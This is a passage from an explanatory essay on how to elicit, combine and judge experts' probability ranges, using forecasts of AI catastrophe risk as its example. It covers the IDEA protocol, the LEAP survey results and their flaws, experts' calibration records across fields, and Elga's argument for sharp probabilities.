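2. What is the highest it could realistically be?
3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you that the true value lies between your lowest and highest figures?

In Speirs-Bridge's three studies, groups of 21 and 24 health experts predicted rates of infectious disease, and 34 ecologists and biologists predicted populations of marine invertebrates. Intervals at the 80 percent level contained the true value 68.1 percent of the time, so the experts were still overconfident by 11.9 percentage points, but much less so than in earlier research. In two of the studies, the four-step question also seemed to reduce overconfidence more than the traditional one. The estimated difference was 0.61 standard deviations, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.04 to 1.18, so the true benefit could be large or close to zero.

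Experts who choose their own confidence levels produce intervals that an analyst can't compare directly. Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, rescale them to a common level. If *L*, *B* and *U* are the lowest figure, best guess and highest figure, *C* the expert's confidence and *S* the level the analyst wants, the new ends are

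*B* − (*B* − *L*) × *S*/*C* and *B* + (*U* − *B*) × *S*/*C*

Suppose an expert forecasts a year's losses from cybercrime at $30 to $70 billion, with a best guess of $45 billion and 60 percent confidence in the range. Stretching the range to 80 percent confidence gives $25 to $78 billion. This method is crude, and the expert can change the result if it doesn't match what they believe.

Experts often ask Hemming and colleagues why they should state a confidence level that the analyst will then override. Stating it seems to make them less overconfident. The guide recommends limiting the answers to between 50 and 100 percent, because an expert who is 40 percent confident in an interval is claiming that the truth probably lies outside it, which hardly anyone who gives such an answer believes. It also recommends asking for the two ends before the best guess, so that experts consider extreme cases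 first. The comparison in the 2010 studies isn't evidence for that order, because it concerned the confidence level.

### The IDEA protocol

The four-step question is for one expert at a time. The IDEA protocol, short for "investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate", is a way to use it with a group. The protocol grew out of the Australian government's requests for better biosecurity decisions.

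Each expert first investigates the question alone and gives a private estimate. A facilitator then shows the group everyone's estimates under codenames and leads a discussion, asking, for example, what could make the true value very high or very low. The discussion is meant to share evidence and expose different readings of the question, and the experts don't have to agree. Each expert then makes a second private estimate. An analyst combines these second estimates, usually by averaging the lowest figures, the best guesses and the highest figures separately.

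Hemming and colleagues recommend ten to twenty participants with varied backgrounds, because age, publications and reputation are poor guides to who will judge well. They allow about two weeks for the first round when experts work remotely, and at most 15 to 20 questions a day when experts meet in person. They also advise organisers to withhold background information until the discussion, since experts may anchor on any number it contains.

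One of their examples shows how much discussion can matter. A group estimated the density of crown-of-thorns starfish on part of the Great Barrier Reef. In the first round, all but one of the experts gave a best guess of 0.5 or less, but the other's was so high that the average was 10.16. After the discussion, only three experts changed their estimates, and the average fell to 0.32, much closer to the true figure of 0.14.

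Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) tested the protocol on a larger scale in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*. They randomly divided 76 participants into eight groups, which estimated the outcomes of 14 future events on the reef. Pooled judgements were almost always better than individual ones, and discussion improved both by removing ambiguities.

### What changes for the probability of one event

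The fourth step makes no sense for a range of probabilities for a single event, because the outcome can't fall inside or outside the range. The forecaster would have to give a probability for a probability. IDEA therefore uses only the first three steps for such events, and the forecaster gives the lowest plausible probability, the highest plausible probability and a best guess. Hemming and colleagues chose words like "plausible" to discourage people from answering 0 and 100 percent, which would be safe but useless.

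An analyst can't rescale ranges that were given without a confidence level. One forecaster's range of 10 to 90 percent may cover every value they consider conceivable, while another's covers only the values they consider likely, and the analyst can't tell which from the figures. The developers of the protocol treat the ends of such a range mainly as a way to get people to think harder about their best guess.

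The researchers also used them this way in a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency began in 2011. Groups answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether Turkey would release the Kurdish leader Abdullah Öcalan before April 2013. About three quarters of the participants whose scores the researchers compared had better average Brier scores after discussion. This is good evidence that discussion improves estimates of probabilities as well as quantities, at least for questions that resolve within a year or so. But the researchers calculated those scores from the best guesses alone, so the result doesn't show that the ends of the ranges were informative.

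An interviewer who wants to use the ends of a range therefore has to give them a meaning. Prices do this for a credal set. For a forecaster whose estimate might move, the interviewer can apply all four steps to the estimate the forecaster will hold in a year: "What is the lowest it could realistically be, the highest, your best guess, and how confident are you that it will lie between them?" A year later, the interviewer can ask for the new estimate and see whether it fell inside the interval. This tests how well forecasters predict their own estimates, not whether they are right about AI, and they could pass by never changing their estimates.

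### Conditional questions on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

When a wide range comes from different scenarios, it is best to put each scenario in the question. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), described in a 2025 paper of the same name by Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, has done this on a large scale. Its monthly surveys are answered by 339 experts from industry, universities and policy organisations, along with superforecasters and members of the public.

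The organisers ask for percentiles when a question is about a quantity. The median expert's 50th percentile forecast was that generative AI would assist with 18 percent of US work hours in 2030. Their 25th percentile was 9 percent, which means they saw a three in four chance that the share would be at least 9 percent.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the panel, conducted the ninth survey, Wave 9, from 19 May to 10 June 2026. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the results. The institute asked forecasters for the probability of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. They answered once for a world where AI progress by 2030 is slow and AI remains a capable assistant to human workers, and once for a world where progress is rapid and AI matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. The median expert's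 answers were as follows.

| Catastrophe by | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid | Rapid ÷ slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 12.5 |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 5 |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5 |

The fivefold difference may overstate how much slowing AI down would reduce the risk, because rapid progress may be more likely in worlds that are riskier for other reasons, such as governments regulating less. The Forecasting Research Institute claims only that the questions "partially identify" the risk that rapid progress adds. The condition also covers progress only up to 2030, so the figures for 2050 and 2100 depend partly on what the forecasters expect to happen afterwards.

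The experts gave much higher probabilities for smaller harms. The median expert gave a 62 percent chance that AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The median superforecaster said 70 percent, and the median member of the public said 35 percent. If such an event happens, both experts and superforecasters gave a 50 percent chance that it would come by 2035 and a 25 percent chance that it would come by 2031. Multiplying the experts' medians gives a rough overall chance of 31 percent by 2035 and 16 percent by 2031. The forecasters most often expected the cause to be a cyberattack or an error that AI introduces into critical infrastructure.

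The same people in the same survey therefore gave answers between 1 and 62 percent about harm from AI by 2050. A journalist who asked them for "the risk from AI" without specifying the event could have received either figure.

The survey also asked about quantities and political outcomes under the scenarios. The median expert expected cybercrime losses reported to the FBI to reach $46 billion in 2031 if progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. The median expert gave a roughly 25 percent chance that, with rapid progress, two of the eight democracies among today's ten largest economies would become authoritarian by 2040. In the rapid scenario, the median forecast was a 15 percent chance of a global catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and a 10 percent chance of an AI-related one.

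The wording of the event matters. For example, the median expert gave a 50 percent chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. This didn't count, because Anthropic had already released them. Without the words "initial public release", forecasters could have argued about whether the question had resolved.

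Scenarios can also describe how people respond to AI instead of how capable it becomes. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) asked experts to judge 24 risks under business as usual and under "pragmatic mitigations". Even with the mitigations, the experts put the likelihood of catastrophic harm from AI's dangerous capabilities above 10 percent. That is far higher than LEAP's figures for 2030, although the experts were looking only about five years ahead. The two surveys don't necessarily conflict, since "catastrophic harm" can include much that falls short of killing a tenth of humanity.

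Conditional questions can also show what forecasters disagree about, which overall forecasts alone cannot. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked for the chance of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress, and for economic outcomes under each. They told respondents that the scenarios described what AI could do, whether or not anyone adopted it, and that an ability counted only if AI was as cheap and reliable at it as humans. Most of the experts' disagreement about the long-run economy was about the effects of highly capable AI, and less was about how soon such AI would arrive.

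### Turning two scenarios into one figure

Suppose, much as in the earlier example about joint government action, that "10 to 90 percent" means a 90 percent risk if the race to build advanced AI continues and a 10 percent risk if governments slow it down. If the forecaster gives a slowdown a 30 percent chance, the overall probability is

0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66

The forecaster's overall figure is 66 percent, well above the 50 percent in the middle of their range. They may be unsure about the 30 percent. If they would accept anything from 20 to 40 percent, the overall figure runs from 74 down to 58 percent. This new range is 16 percentage points wide, compared with 80 for the original.

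Recording all three numbers also makes the forecast easier to update. If governments sign an agreement that doubles the odds of a slowdown, from 3:7 to 6:7, the probability of a slowdown rises to 46 percent and the overall risk falls to 53 percent. The forecaster doesn't have to reconsider the whole problem. Whether a slowdown happens by a stated date can also be known long before anyone knows whether there will be a catastrophe, so at least that part of the forecast can be scored.

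The calculation works only if the two scenarios cover every possibility and don't overlap. A two-year pause followed by a renewed race could count as either. The interviewer should define a slowdown precisely, for instance by how long it must last, or add a third scenario with its own risk.

### Signs of a badly asked question

Survey organisers sometimes misreport their own question, which strongly suggests that respondents misread it too. LEAP's first report included a question about whether AI progress by 2030 would be slow, moderate or rapid. The report originally stated that the average expert saw a 23 percent chance of the rapid scenario. As the blogger titotal explains in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the organisers had asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose "rapid" in 2030.

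The right answers to these two questions can differ a lot. A forecaster who gives rapid progress a 23 percent chance, and expects 90 percent of panellists to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20 percent if it doesn't, should predict a share of 36 percent (0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2). The question ran to three and a half pages, mostly descriptions of the scenarios, and at least one superforecaster later admitted misreading it. The organisers corrected the report. They had asked about panellists' votes because votes can be counted in 2030, whereas people may still disagree about how fast progress was. titotal suggests asking first for the forecaster's own probability and then separately for a prediction of the panel's votes, which would give a direct probability as well as a prediction that can be checked.

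The same question made respondents choose among three scenarios. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* objected that anyone who thought even the slow scenario too ambitious had to choose "slow", so the results couldn't distinguish them from people who found that scenario about right. A "none of these" option with space for a comment would have solved this.

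Numbers in the briefing material may also influence forecasters' estimates. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, the material on AI risk listed seven earlier estimates, four of them exactly 5 percent. The experts' median for extinction by 2100 was 3 percent. They might have reached that figure anyway, but nobody can tell, because the organisers didn't collect estimates from a similar group that hadn't seen the list.

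Some problems, such as a range that stays at 10 to 90 percent whatever the deadline, show up only when an interviewer compares a person's answers. Single figures can also have implications that the person didn't intend. On a podcast, Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, put his p(doom) at about 12 percent and the chance of extinction by 2050 at 9 percent or more. Together these figures imply at least a 75 percent chance that doom, if it comes, will take the form of extinction by 2050. One listener, whose own figures implied 17 percent, thought this much too high. Buterin may have meant it, or he may have answered the two questions without comparing them. The interviewer could have found out by telling him the 75 percent figure and asking whether he agreed with it.

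## How experts' stated uncertainty has held up in other fields

Nobody can check forecasts of an AI catastrophe against what happened, but experts' record in other fields can help an interviewer decide how far to trust a clearly stated range. Psychologists, economists and risk analysts have been studying that record since the 1960s. They have checked intervals for quantities, such as next year's stock return, and probabilities of events, such as rain tomorrow. The intervals have been too narrow in almost every field, while the probabilities have ranged from nearly perfect to worse than a constant guess of 50 percent.

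### Intervals for quantities

The basic measure for a set of intervals is coverage, the share that contain the true value. If an expert gives 50 intervals at 80 percent confidence and 30 of them contain the true value, coverage is 60 percent, which is 20 points too low. Psychologists call this overprecision. It differs from optimism because a forecaster whose best guesses are right on average can still give intervals that are too narrow.

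Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa described the classic experiments in *A progress report on the training of probability assessors*, which they wrote in 1969. They asked people to estimate quantities such as the country's yearly egg production. For each quantity, people gave five figures, which the true value was supposed to have a 1, 25, 50, 75 and 99 percent chance of falling below. The second and fourth figures make a 50 percent interval, which should have contained half the true values but contained only about a third. The first and fifth figures make a 98 percent interval, which should have missed 2 percent of the true values. It missed about a third of them, and still missed about a fifth after people had seen their results and tried again.

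Alpert and Raiffa thought that telling everyone to widen their intervals wasn't a good enough remedy, because the size of the error varied so much between people and between questions. *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50% subjective probability ranges* (2025) quotes the passage in which they say this.

Later experiments had similar results. According to a dissertation by Haran, people's 90 percent intervals typically contain the right answer about half the time. Haran developed a method that reduces this overconfidence by dividing all the possible values into bins and asking people for the probability of each, so they can't overlook the extremes.

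Professionals have done no better on questions in their own fields. In the 1970s the engineers Hynes and Vanmarcke asked seven well-known specialists how much more height would make a test embankment collapse. Each gave an interval meant to have a 50 percent chance of containing the answer, and all seven intervals missed. Because the specialists were all forecasting the same embankment, their misses are closer to one piece of evidence than to seven. In 2024 Sandy Campbell and Don Moore examined decades of forecasts by professional economists for a long-running American survey. The economists were 53 percent confident on average and right 23 percent of the time.

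The largest test of this kind is on company finance chiefs. *Managerial Miscalibration* (Ben-David, Graham and Harvey, 2013) used 40 quarterly surveys from June 2001 to March 2011. Each survey asked them to forecast the return on the S&P 500 share index over the coming year. It also asked for a low figure that the return had a one-in-ten chance of falling below, and a high figure that it had a one-in-ten chance of exceeding. The range between these two figures is an 80 percent interval. The paper compared 13,346 of these intervals with the market's actual returns.

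| Surveys | Return below the interval | Inside | Above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-calibrated forecasters, for comparison | 10% | 80% | 10% |
| All 40 | 30.5% | 36.3% | 33.2% |
| June 2003 to November 2006, a calm period | 5.3% | 59.1% | 35.5% |
| Those when markets expected above-average turbulence | 40.8% | 23.0% | 36.2% |

The effective sample is smaller than the number of forecasts, because everyone in a survey was forecasting the same return and the forecast years overlap. Allowing for the overlap, Ben-David and his co-authors put the standard error of the coverage at 7.8 percentage points. Coverage of 36 percent is still more than five standard errors below 80 percent. They also checked whether the finance chiefs were bad with numbers, by asking how many years it takes to turn $1 into $1 million if the money doubles every year. Those who guessed badly were no more overprecise than the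 rest. A separate study of Japanese chief executives also found coverage of 36.3 percent.

*The Persistence of Miscalibration* (Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues, 2020), a follow-up that extended the data to 2017, found that the forecasts were unbiased, since the average forecast and the average return were both about 5 percent. But returns had a standard deviation of 17.1 percentage points, and the average interval was only 14.3 points wide. If returns follow a bell curve, an interval that extends 7.15 points either side of the centre contains 32 percent of them. Actual coverage over the whole period was 31.5 percent, so the misses can be explained by the intervals being too narrow. To contain 80 percent of returns, the intervals needed to be about 44 points wide, three times their actual width.

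Finance chiefs can look up past returns and find out every year how accurate their forecasts were, but they learned little from this feedback. After a miss, they widened their next interval by about 2 percentage points on average. The increase was 3 points after a first miss and had fallen to zero by the ninth. Those who were most overprecise at the start widened their intervals least, by 3.2 percent of the interval's width, compared with 23.7 percent for those who were best calibrated at the start. In the surveys after mid-2011, only 24 percent of the intervals contained the actual return.

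Their intervals for the average return over ten years were closer to the right width. They averaged 9.4 points, against 12.4 for the historical record, so they were about three quarters as wide as they should have been, instead of a third. This is the only evidence in the data that people allow more for uncertainty when they look further ahead, and it is weak because the historical comparison runs from 1950 to 2011 and contains only about six separate decades.

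### Cooke's test questions

Stock returns are hard for anyone to predict, and a finance chief who fills in a voluntary survey has little reason to try hard. The mathematician Roger Cooke has collected evidence from experts working on paid studies in their own fields. In his method, the classical model, analysts mix the questions they care about with test questions from the same field. The analysts know the answers to the test questions, or will soon learn them, but the experts don't. Each expert gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for every question, which makes a 90 percent interval around a median.

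The analysts then calculate how likely a well-calibrated expert would be to do this badly by chance. In an example from Colson and Cooke's *Expert Elicitation* (2018), a well-calibrated expert who answers ten test questions has a 7 percent chance of missing three or more, a 1 percent chance of missing four or more and a 0.2 percent chance of missing five or more. The full score works the same way but also counts how many true values fall above and below the median. A second score rewards narrow intervals, because otherwise an expert could pass by giving very wide ones.

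In a study of invasive species in the North American Great Lakes, nine experts answered 13 test questions on matters such as the 2006 commercial fish catch, for which government agencies had not yet published figures. The best expert's accuracy score was 0.45, which means a well-calibrated expert would do at least that badly 45 percent of the time. The worst expert's score was about one in a billion. All nine had good credentials, so the analysts couldn't have used credentials to decide which of them to believe.

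Across 33 such studies, only 87 of 320 experts scored above 0.05, the usual threshold in statistics. *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2019) extended the collection to 49 studies, on subjects from volcanoes to airport safety, and 133 of 516 experts passed. The other 383 failed, whereas only about 26 would have failed by chance if all 516 had been well calibrated.

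These scores don't show how often the intervals missed, but one panel's data do. Nane and Cooke (2024), in *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*, list where the true values fell in the forecasts of 20 ice sheet experts, who each answered 16 test questions. Counting the entries shows that the experts' 90 percent intervals contained the true value 54 to 60 percent of the time, depending on whether a value exactly at the end of an interval counts as inside. One expert's intervals clearly missed on 1 of the 16 questions, and another's on 12.

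In the same data, experts tended to miss in the same direction on the same questions. On one question, the true value was at or above the top of the interval for 18 of the 20 experts. Differences between questions explained 55 percent of the variation in where the true value fell relative to the experts' intervals, while differences between experts explained less than 2 percent. A panel's members may therefore agree because they share a mistaken assumption.

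Experts nonetheless differ in how well they judge their own uncertainty, and luck doesn't fully explain the differences. Cooke and his co-authors tested this by randomly shuffling answers among the members of each panel, a thousand times per study. If the differences were only luck, the real panel's average accuracy should have beaten 95 percent of the shuffled versions in two or three of the 49 studies, but it did so in 20. *Continuous Distributions and Measures of Statistical Accuracy for Structured Expert Judgment* (Rongen, Nane and colleagues, 2025) rescored the 49 studies with five measures of accuracy, and four of them supported giving some experts more weight than others.

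An interval is hard to correct after the expert has given it. In the studies where experts had stated five percentiles, Rongen and his co-authors removed two and used two kinds of curve, fitted to the other three, to reconstruct them. Neither kind predicted the missing percentiles well. Rescaling intervals, as the IDEA protocol does, involves a similar guess.

### Probabilities of events

American weather forecasters are the best-known example of experts whose stated probabilities have held up. They have published probabilities of rain since 1965, and Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler checked about 25,000 of these forecasts, made in Chicago over the four years to 1976. When forecasters said 30 percent, it rained about 30 percent of the time, and the match was almost as close at other probabilities.

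Weather forecasters were also good at giving intervals, which shows that overprecision, though common, is not inevitable. Murphy and Winkler's *Credible Interval Temperature Forecasting* reports an experiment in which four experienced forecasters gave 50 and 75 percent intervals for the day's highest or lowest temperature. The intervals contained the actual temperature close to 50 and 75 percent of the time.

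Canadian intelligence analysts have done well on a subject with much less data. In 2014 David Mandel and Alan Barnes assessed 1,514 forecasts from intelligence reports and found that the analysts were good at separating events that would happen from those that wouldn't. Their main fault was underconfidence, as they gave probabilities closer to 50 percent than their knowledge justified.

A badly underconfident forecaster can score better than a perfectly calibrated one. Nane and Cooke imagine two forecasters who each make 1,000 forecasts of rain and use probabilities of 5, 15, 25 and so on up to 95 percent equally often. The first is perfectly calibrated. The second is badly underconfident: it rains on only 1 percent of the days given a probability below 50 percent, and on 99 percent of the others. The second forecaster still gets a much better average Brier score, 0.09 against 0.17, because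 their forecasts separate wet days from dry ones so well. Good calibration alone shows little skill, since a forecaster can achieve it by giving the long-run frequency of rain every day.

Over about two decades, Philip Tetlock collected more than 80,000 forecasts from 284 people who made their living commenting on politics and economics. Most questions had three possible outcomes, such as more, less or about the same of something. On average, the experts did worse than if they had given each outcome the same probability. Tetlock found that "foxes", who drew on many sources and perspectives, did better than "hedgehogs", who relied on one big idea.

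Being close to a subject improves experts' forecasts less than one might expect. *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials* examines predictions by scientists in charge of medical trials about how their own trials would go. The table gives the study's averages.

| Event | Average forecast | How often it happened | Average Brier score |
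|---|---|---|---|
| The trial achieves its main result | 59.6% | 43.3% | 0.25 |
| It recruits enough patients | 78.8% | 42.7% | 0.38 |
| It closes on time | 72.2% | 13.4% | 0.52 |

On the first question, the investigators did no better than someone who always answers 50 percent, and on the others they did much worse. Forecasting the overall frequency of each event would have scored 0.26 for recruitment and 0.14 for closing on time. The investigators were too hopeful about all the trials, but they could tell better ones from worse ones. Given one trial that achieved its main result and one that didn't, they would have given the successful one the higher probability 77 percent of the time.

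Cancer researchers were also too optimistic in predicting whether five laboratory studies would give the same results when repeated. None did, and the average Brier score was 0.40, according to *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?* The researchers identified as experts scored 0.44, slightly worse than the general group's 0.38. Five studies with the same outcome are a small test, though, and anyone who was generally pessimistic would have scored well.

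### How finely people can judge a probability

Exact percentages are useful only if experts can make finer distinctions than "likely" and "unlikely". The rounding study mentioned earlier, *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018), tested this with forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, an entrant in the US intelligence tournament that began in 2011. The forecasts came from 1,832 people and covered 380 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb by a given date. The researchers divided the scale from 0 to 100 percent into equal bins, moved every forecast to the middle of its bin, and recalculated the Brier scores. With three bins, for example, every forecast below 33 percent became 16.7 percent.

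| Number of bins | Average rise in Brier score, all forecasters | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.9% | 40% |
| 3 | 11.8% | 236% |
| 2 | 31.4% | 562% |

Rounding hurt the best forecasters most. The superforecasters' figures look dramatic partly because their scores were already close to zero. If a superforecaster gives a 2 percent chance to an event that doesn't happen, rounding the forecast to 16.7 percent raises the score from 0.0004 to 0.028, which is about seventy times as high but a difference of only 0.027.

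Friedman and his co-authors also looked for the smallest number of bins at which the loss was no longer statistically detectable. The average was about 6 for a question and about 11 for an individual superforecaster. This means that differences of about 17 percentage points in a group's forecasts on a typical question contained real information, as did differences of about 9 points in a typical superforecaster's forecasts. These figures probably understate the forecasters' precision, because the researchers chose cautious statistical methods.

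The exception was at the ends of the scale. When the researchers rounded forecasts below 14 percent to the middle of that bin, about 7 percent, the median score for forecasters as a whole improved slightly. It improved much more under a logarithmic scoring rule, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. Superforecasters' scores got worse under both rules. It seems that most people who say 1 or 2 percent can't reliably tell it from 7 percent, but a few can. Rounding the odds, a method that the forum post *Precision of Sets of Forecasts* describes, would be a better way to test this on very small probabilities, because one in a million and one in ten fall into the same bin when all bins are equally wide.

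### What the good records have in common

Weather forecasters predict the same few things every day, learn the answer within a day or two, and rarely face disputes about the outcome. They can therefore discover that they say 70 percent too often and correct this. A medical investigator may run only a handful of trials in a career, each of which takes years, and may not remember how confident they were by the time the results arrive.

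The finance chiefs had a clear question, decades of past returns and an answer every year, but that wasn't enough to make their intervals reliable. Yearly feedback is slow compared with daily feedback, though, and nobody scored them or seems to have made them look at their earlier intervals. Practice and instruction seem to help. In the Good Judgment Project, one hour of randomly assigned training in probability improved forecasters' Brier scores. The trained forecasters and those who answered more questions could also make finer distinctions between probabilities. Education, mathematical ability and thinking style were barely related to this skill once the researchers allowed for a forecaster's overall accuracy.

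The Canadian analysts are harder to explain, because world politics offers few similar cases and the answers can take months. Perhaps they were more cautious because they had to put their names to forecasts that officials would rely on, whereas Tetlock's pundits were anonymous. Caution would fit the direction of their errors. The usual warning against overconfidence could therefore do harm in some organisations. Mandel and Tetlock (2018), in *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence*, complain that intelligence agencies adopt training methods on the word of respected insiders without testing them, and suggest that current practice may well be making analysis worse.

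### How far ahead accuracy lasts

Most of the good records come from short-range forecasts. Rain forecasts cover the next day or so, and forecasters in the Friedman study made their predictions an average of 76 days before the question closed. In that study, rounding made forecasts less accurate on both shorter-range and longer-range questions, so the results don't depend on last-minute forecasts. But the tournament had no questions that would take several years to resolve.

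In their 2015 book *Superforecasting*, Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner wrote that experts in Tetlock's earlier research found it easiest to beat chance on questions about the next year, and that their accuracy fell to roughly chance three to five years ahead. These were ordinary experts without training or teams, so better forecasters might beat chance further ahead. Nobody has run a tournament like the Good Judgment Project with thousands of forecasts and a horizon of decades, because the results would take decades to arrive.

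### What carries over to AI risk

The evidence on intervals applies most directly to quantities, such as the year when AI will match human workers or the cost of AI-enabled crime. Experts' intervals for these are probably too narrow. If an expert's 90 percent intervals contain the true value only 60 percent of the time, as in the ice-sheet panel, and the errors follow a bell curve, the intervals need to be about twice as wide. Finance chiefs' intervals needed to be three times as wide. An analyst who has no test results for a forecaster could double the width of the forecaster's intervals as a rough starting point, though Alpert and Raiffa objected that people and questions differ too much for one correction to suit them all.

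Finance chiefs' intervals for the market's return were too narrow, but that isn't evidence that a range of 10 to 90 percent for the probability of a catastrophe is better than 30 to 50 percent. Their intervals could be checked by counting how often the return fell outside them. A probability range for a single event can't be checked this way, because the event either happens or doesn't, and neither result shows whether the range was wide enough.

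Overprecision does affect the probabilities of events, but in another way. A forecaster who is too sure of how the year will go gives too low a probability to a bad one. Suppose a finance chief expects a return of 5 percent and gives an interval that implies a standard deviation of 5.5 points, the average in the surveys. On a bell curve, that implies only a 0.3 percent chance that the market will fall by more than 10 percent. With the actual standard deviation of 17.1 points, the chance is 19 percent.

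Someone who puts the risk from AI at 0.01 percent because they are confident about how the technology will develop may be overconfident, and so may someone who puts it at 99 percent because they are confident of a particular story of disaster. The remedy in both cases is to move the estimate towards the middle, which a forecaster can do with a single number as well as with a range. This gives some support to people who avoid both extremes, but not to avoiding them automatically, because some risks really are tiny. An astronomer who gives a very low probability to an asteroid strike next year, for example, is not being overconfident.

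If a speaker means "10 to 90 percent" as a forecast of what their own estimate will be in a year, the evidence on intervals does apply. It gives a reason to think the later estimate is more likely to fall outside that range than the speaker expects.

The rounding study is evidence against vague forecasts, at least over short periods. A range from 10 to 90 percent covers about five of the six bins that forecasters could use on a typical question, so it would have been too coarse to be useful in that tournament. Someone who wants precise figures for p(doom) has to argue that the same skill extends from 76 days to decades. Tetlock's finding makes this doubtful. A forecaster who does no better than chance on a three-outcome question can still assign each outcome one third, but for an AI catastrophe there is no agreed list of equally likely outcomes to fall back on, and no past frequency like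 the one that predicted better than the medical investigators did.

Superforecasters' advantage lasted from year to year and across many countries and topics, which is one reason to trust them on AI. Another is that much of the risk from AI depends on governments and companies, which they are used to forecasting. But Colson and Cooke warn against testing experts with general-knowledge questions, because the results don't predict how well an expert will do in their own field. A test has to resemble the question that matters, so a good record on elections might be some reason to trust a forecaster's estimate of whether governments will regulate AI, but very little reason to trust their estimate of whether people could control a superintelligent system.

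Colson and Cooke cite the risk analyst Granger Morgan's view that predictive expertise may not exist for outcomes that depend heavily on how people behave. AI researchers who forecast the results of AI research are in much the same position as the medical investigators, who knew their trials better than anyone and still expected 72 percent of them to close on time.

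## Deciding whether to reduce a range to one number

An analyst who has a forecaster's range of 10 to 90 percent, and no track record to justify narrowing it, must either keep the range or replace it with a single figure. The case for a single figure is strongest when the range is a spread of estimates the forecaster might later hold, and weakest when it is a credal set.

### Averaging possible future estimates

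If a forecaster thinks a year of study is equally likely to leave them at 10 percent or 90 percent, their probability today is 50 percent. A ticket that pays $1 if the catastrophe happens shows why. In a year they will value it at either 10 or 90 cents, so on average it is worth 50 cents to them. Selling it today for 30 cents would be a mistake by their own standards.

This argument applies only if the forecaster expects the later estimate to be better informed. Someone who says 66 percent when gloomy and 33 percent when cheerful has learned nothing between the two estimates. Averaging them is still sensible because it reduces the effect of mood, but that is a different justification.

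The argument also works only if the forecaster can say how likely each later estimate is. If they can say only that the chance of ending up at 90 percent rather than 10 percent is between 25 and 75 percent, the average could be anywhere from 30 to 70 percent. An advocate of single numbers would tell them to average again. An opponent would reply that if the evidence is too weak to settle the probability, it probably can't settle the weights used in the averaging either.

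If an analyst skips the weights and takes the middle of the range, the answer depends on the stage at which they do it. In the earlier example of a chain of five steps, each with a probability of 60 to 90 percent, the overall range was 8 to 59 percent, and its midpoint is 33 percent. Taking the midpoint of each step, 75 percent, and multiplying gives 24 percent.

### Elga's two bets

Elga (2010) argued in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* that a perfectly rational person always has a single probability, even when the evidence is poor. His argument uses two bets on the same claim, such as rain tomorrow.

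| | Claim true | Claim false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | Lose $10 | Win $15 |
| Bet B | Win $15 | Lose $10 |
| Both bets | Win $5 | Win $5 |

Someone offers a person bet A and, right after the person decides whether to take it, bet B. The person knows in advance that both offers are coming, learns nothing about the claim in between, and cares only about the money.

If the person has a single probability *p*, bet A is worth 15 − 25*p* dollars on average, so they should take it when *p* is below 60 percent. Bet B is worth 25*p* − 10 dollars, so they should take it when *p* is above 40 percent. Every probability meets at least one of these conditions, so nobody with a single probability will turn down both bets. For a person whose range is 10 to 90 percent, the average value of each bet runs from −$7.50 to $12.50. If they treat each bet as optional, which seems natural, they may refuse both and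 give up the certain $5 they would get from taking both.

Elga's main premise is that refusing both bets is irrational. He then looks for a rule that forbids this without dictating an exact price for every bet, and rejects each candidate:

- A person could bet as if their probability were the midpoint of the range. At 10 to 80 percent, a $100 ticket would be worth exactly $45. If the evidence is too vague to support a probability of exactly 45 percent, Elga objects, it is also too vague to support a price of exactly $45.
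- Refusing bet A could narrow the person's range to its upper part, so that they accept bet B. This makes people change their beliefs without new evidence. Someone who put on a rain poncho would have to become more confident of rain.
- The person could be obliged to make later choices fit earlier ones. But bet B has the same possible payoffs whether or not the person has already refused bet A, and they care only about payoffs.

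Some of Elga's opponents accept that a rational person may refuse both bets. Isaac Levi thought this followed unavoidably from allowing indeterminate beliefs. Teddy Seidenfeld, a philosopher and statistician, recalled hearing that General George Marshall defined a coward as someone who would take neither side of a bet at favourable odds. Seidenfeld was sure that "cowards may be rational". Elga admits that he has no further argument for his premise and can only ask readers to imagine the case vividly.

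In *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, Elga (2012) withdrew his claim that people who judge each option by its worst expected result can end up refusing both bets. If they think ahead, they see that after accepting A they would also accept B, because the two bets together guarantee a gain of $5. After refusing A, they would refuse B too and gain nothing. They therefore accept both. Sahlin and Weirich, in *Unsharp sharpness*, defend the worst-case rule on these grounds, and Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, also argues that Elga hasn't ruled out every way of deciding with a range.

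The correction weakens the case for the midpoint rule. Elga had thought that people who followed it would at least bet like someone with precise probabilities, but the philosopher Sarah Moss found a case where they don't. One problem is that the midpoints can add up to more or less than 100 percent. For example, if exactly one of three things must happen and a person's range for each is 10 to 80 percent, the midpoints are 45 percent each, or 135 percent in total. Someone who pays 45 cents for a ticket on each outcome spends $1.35, but only one ticket will pay out its $1.

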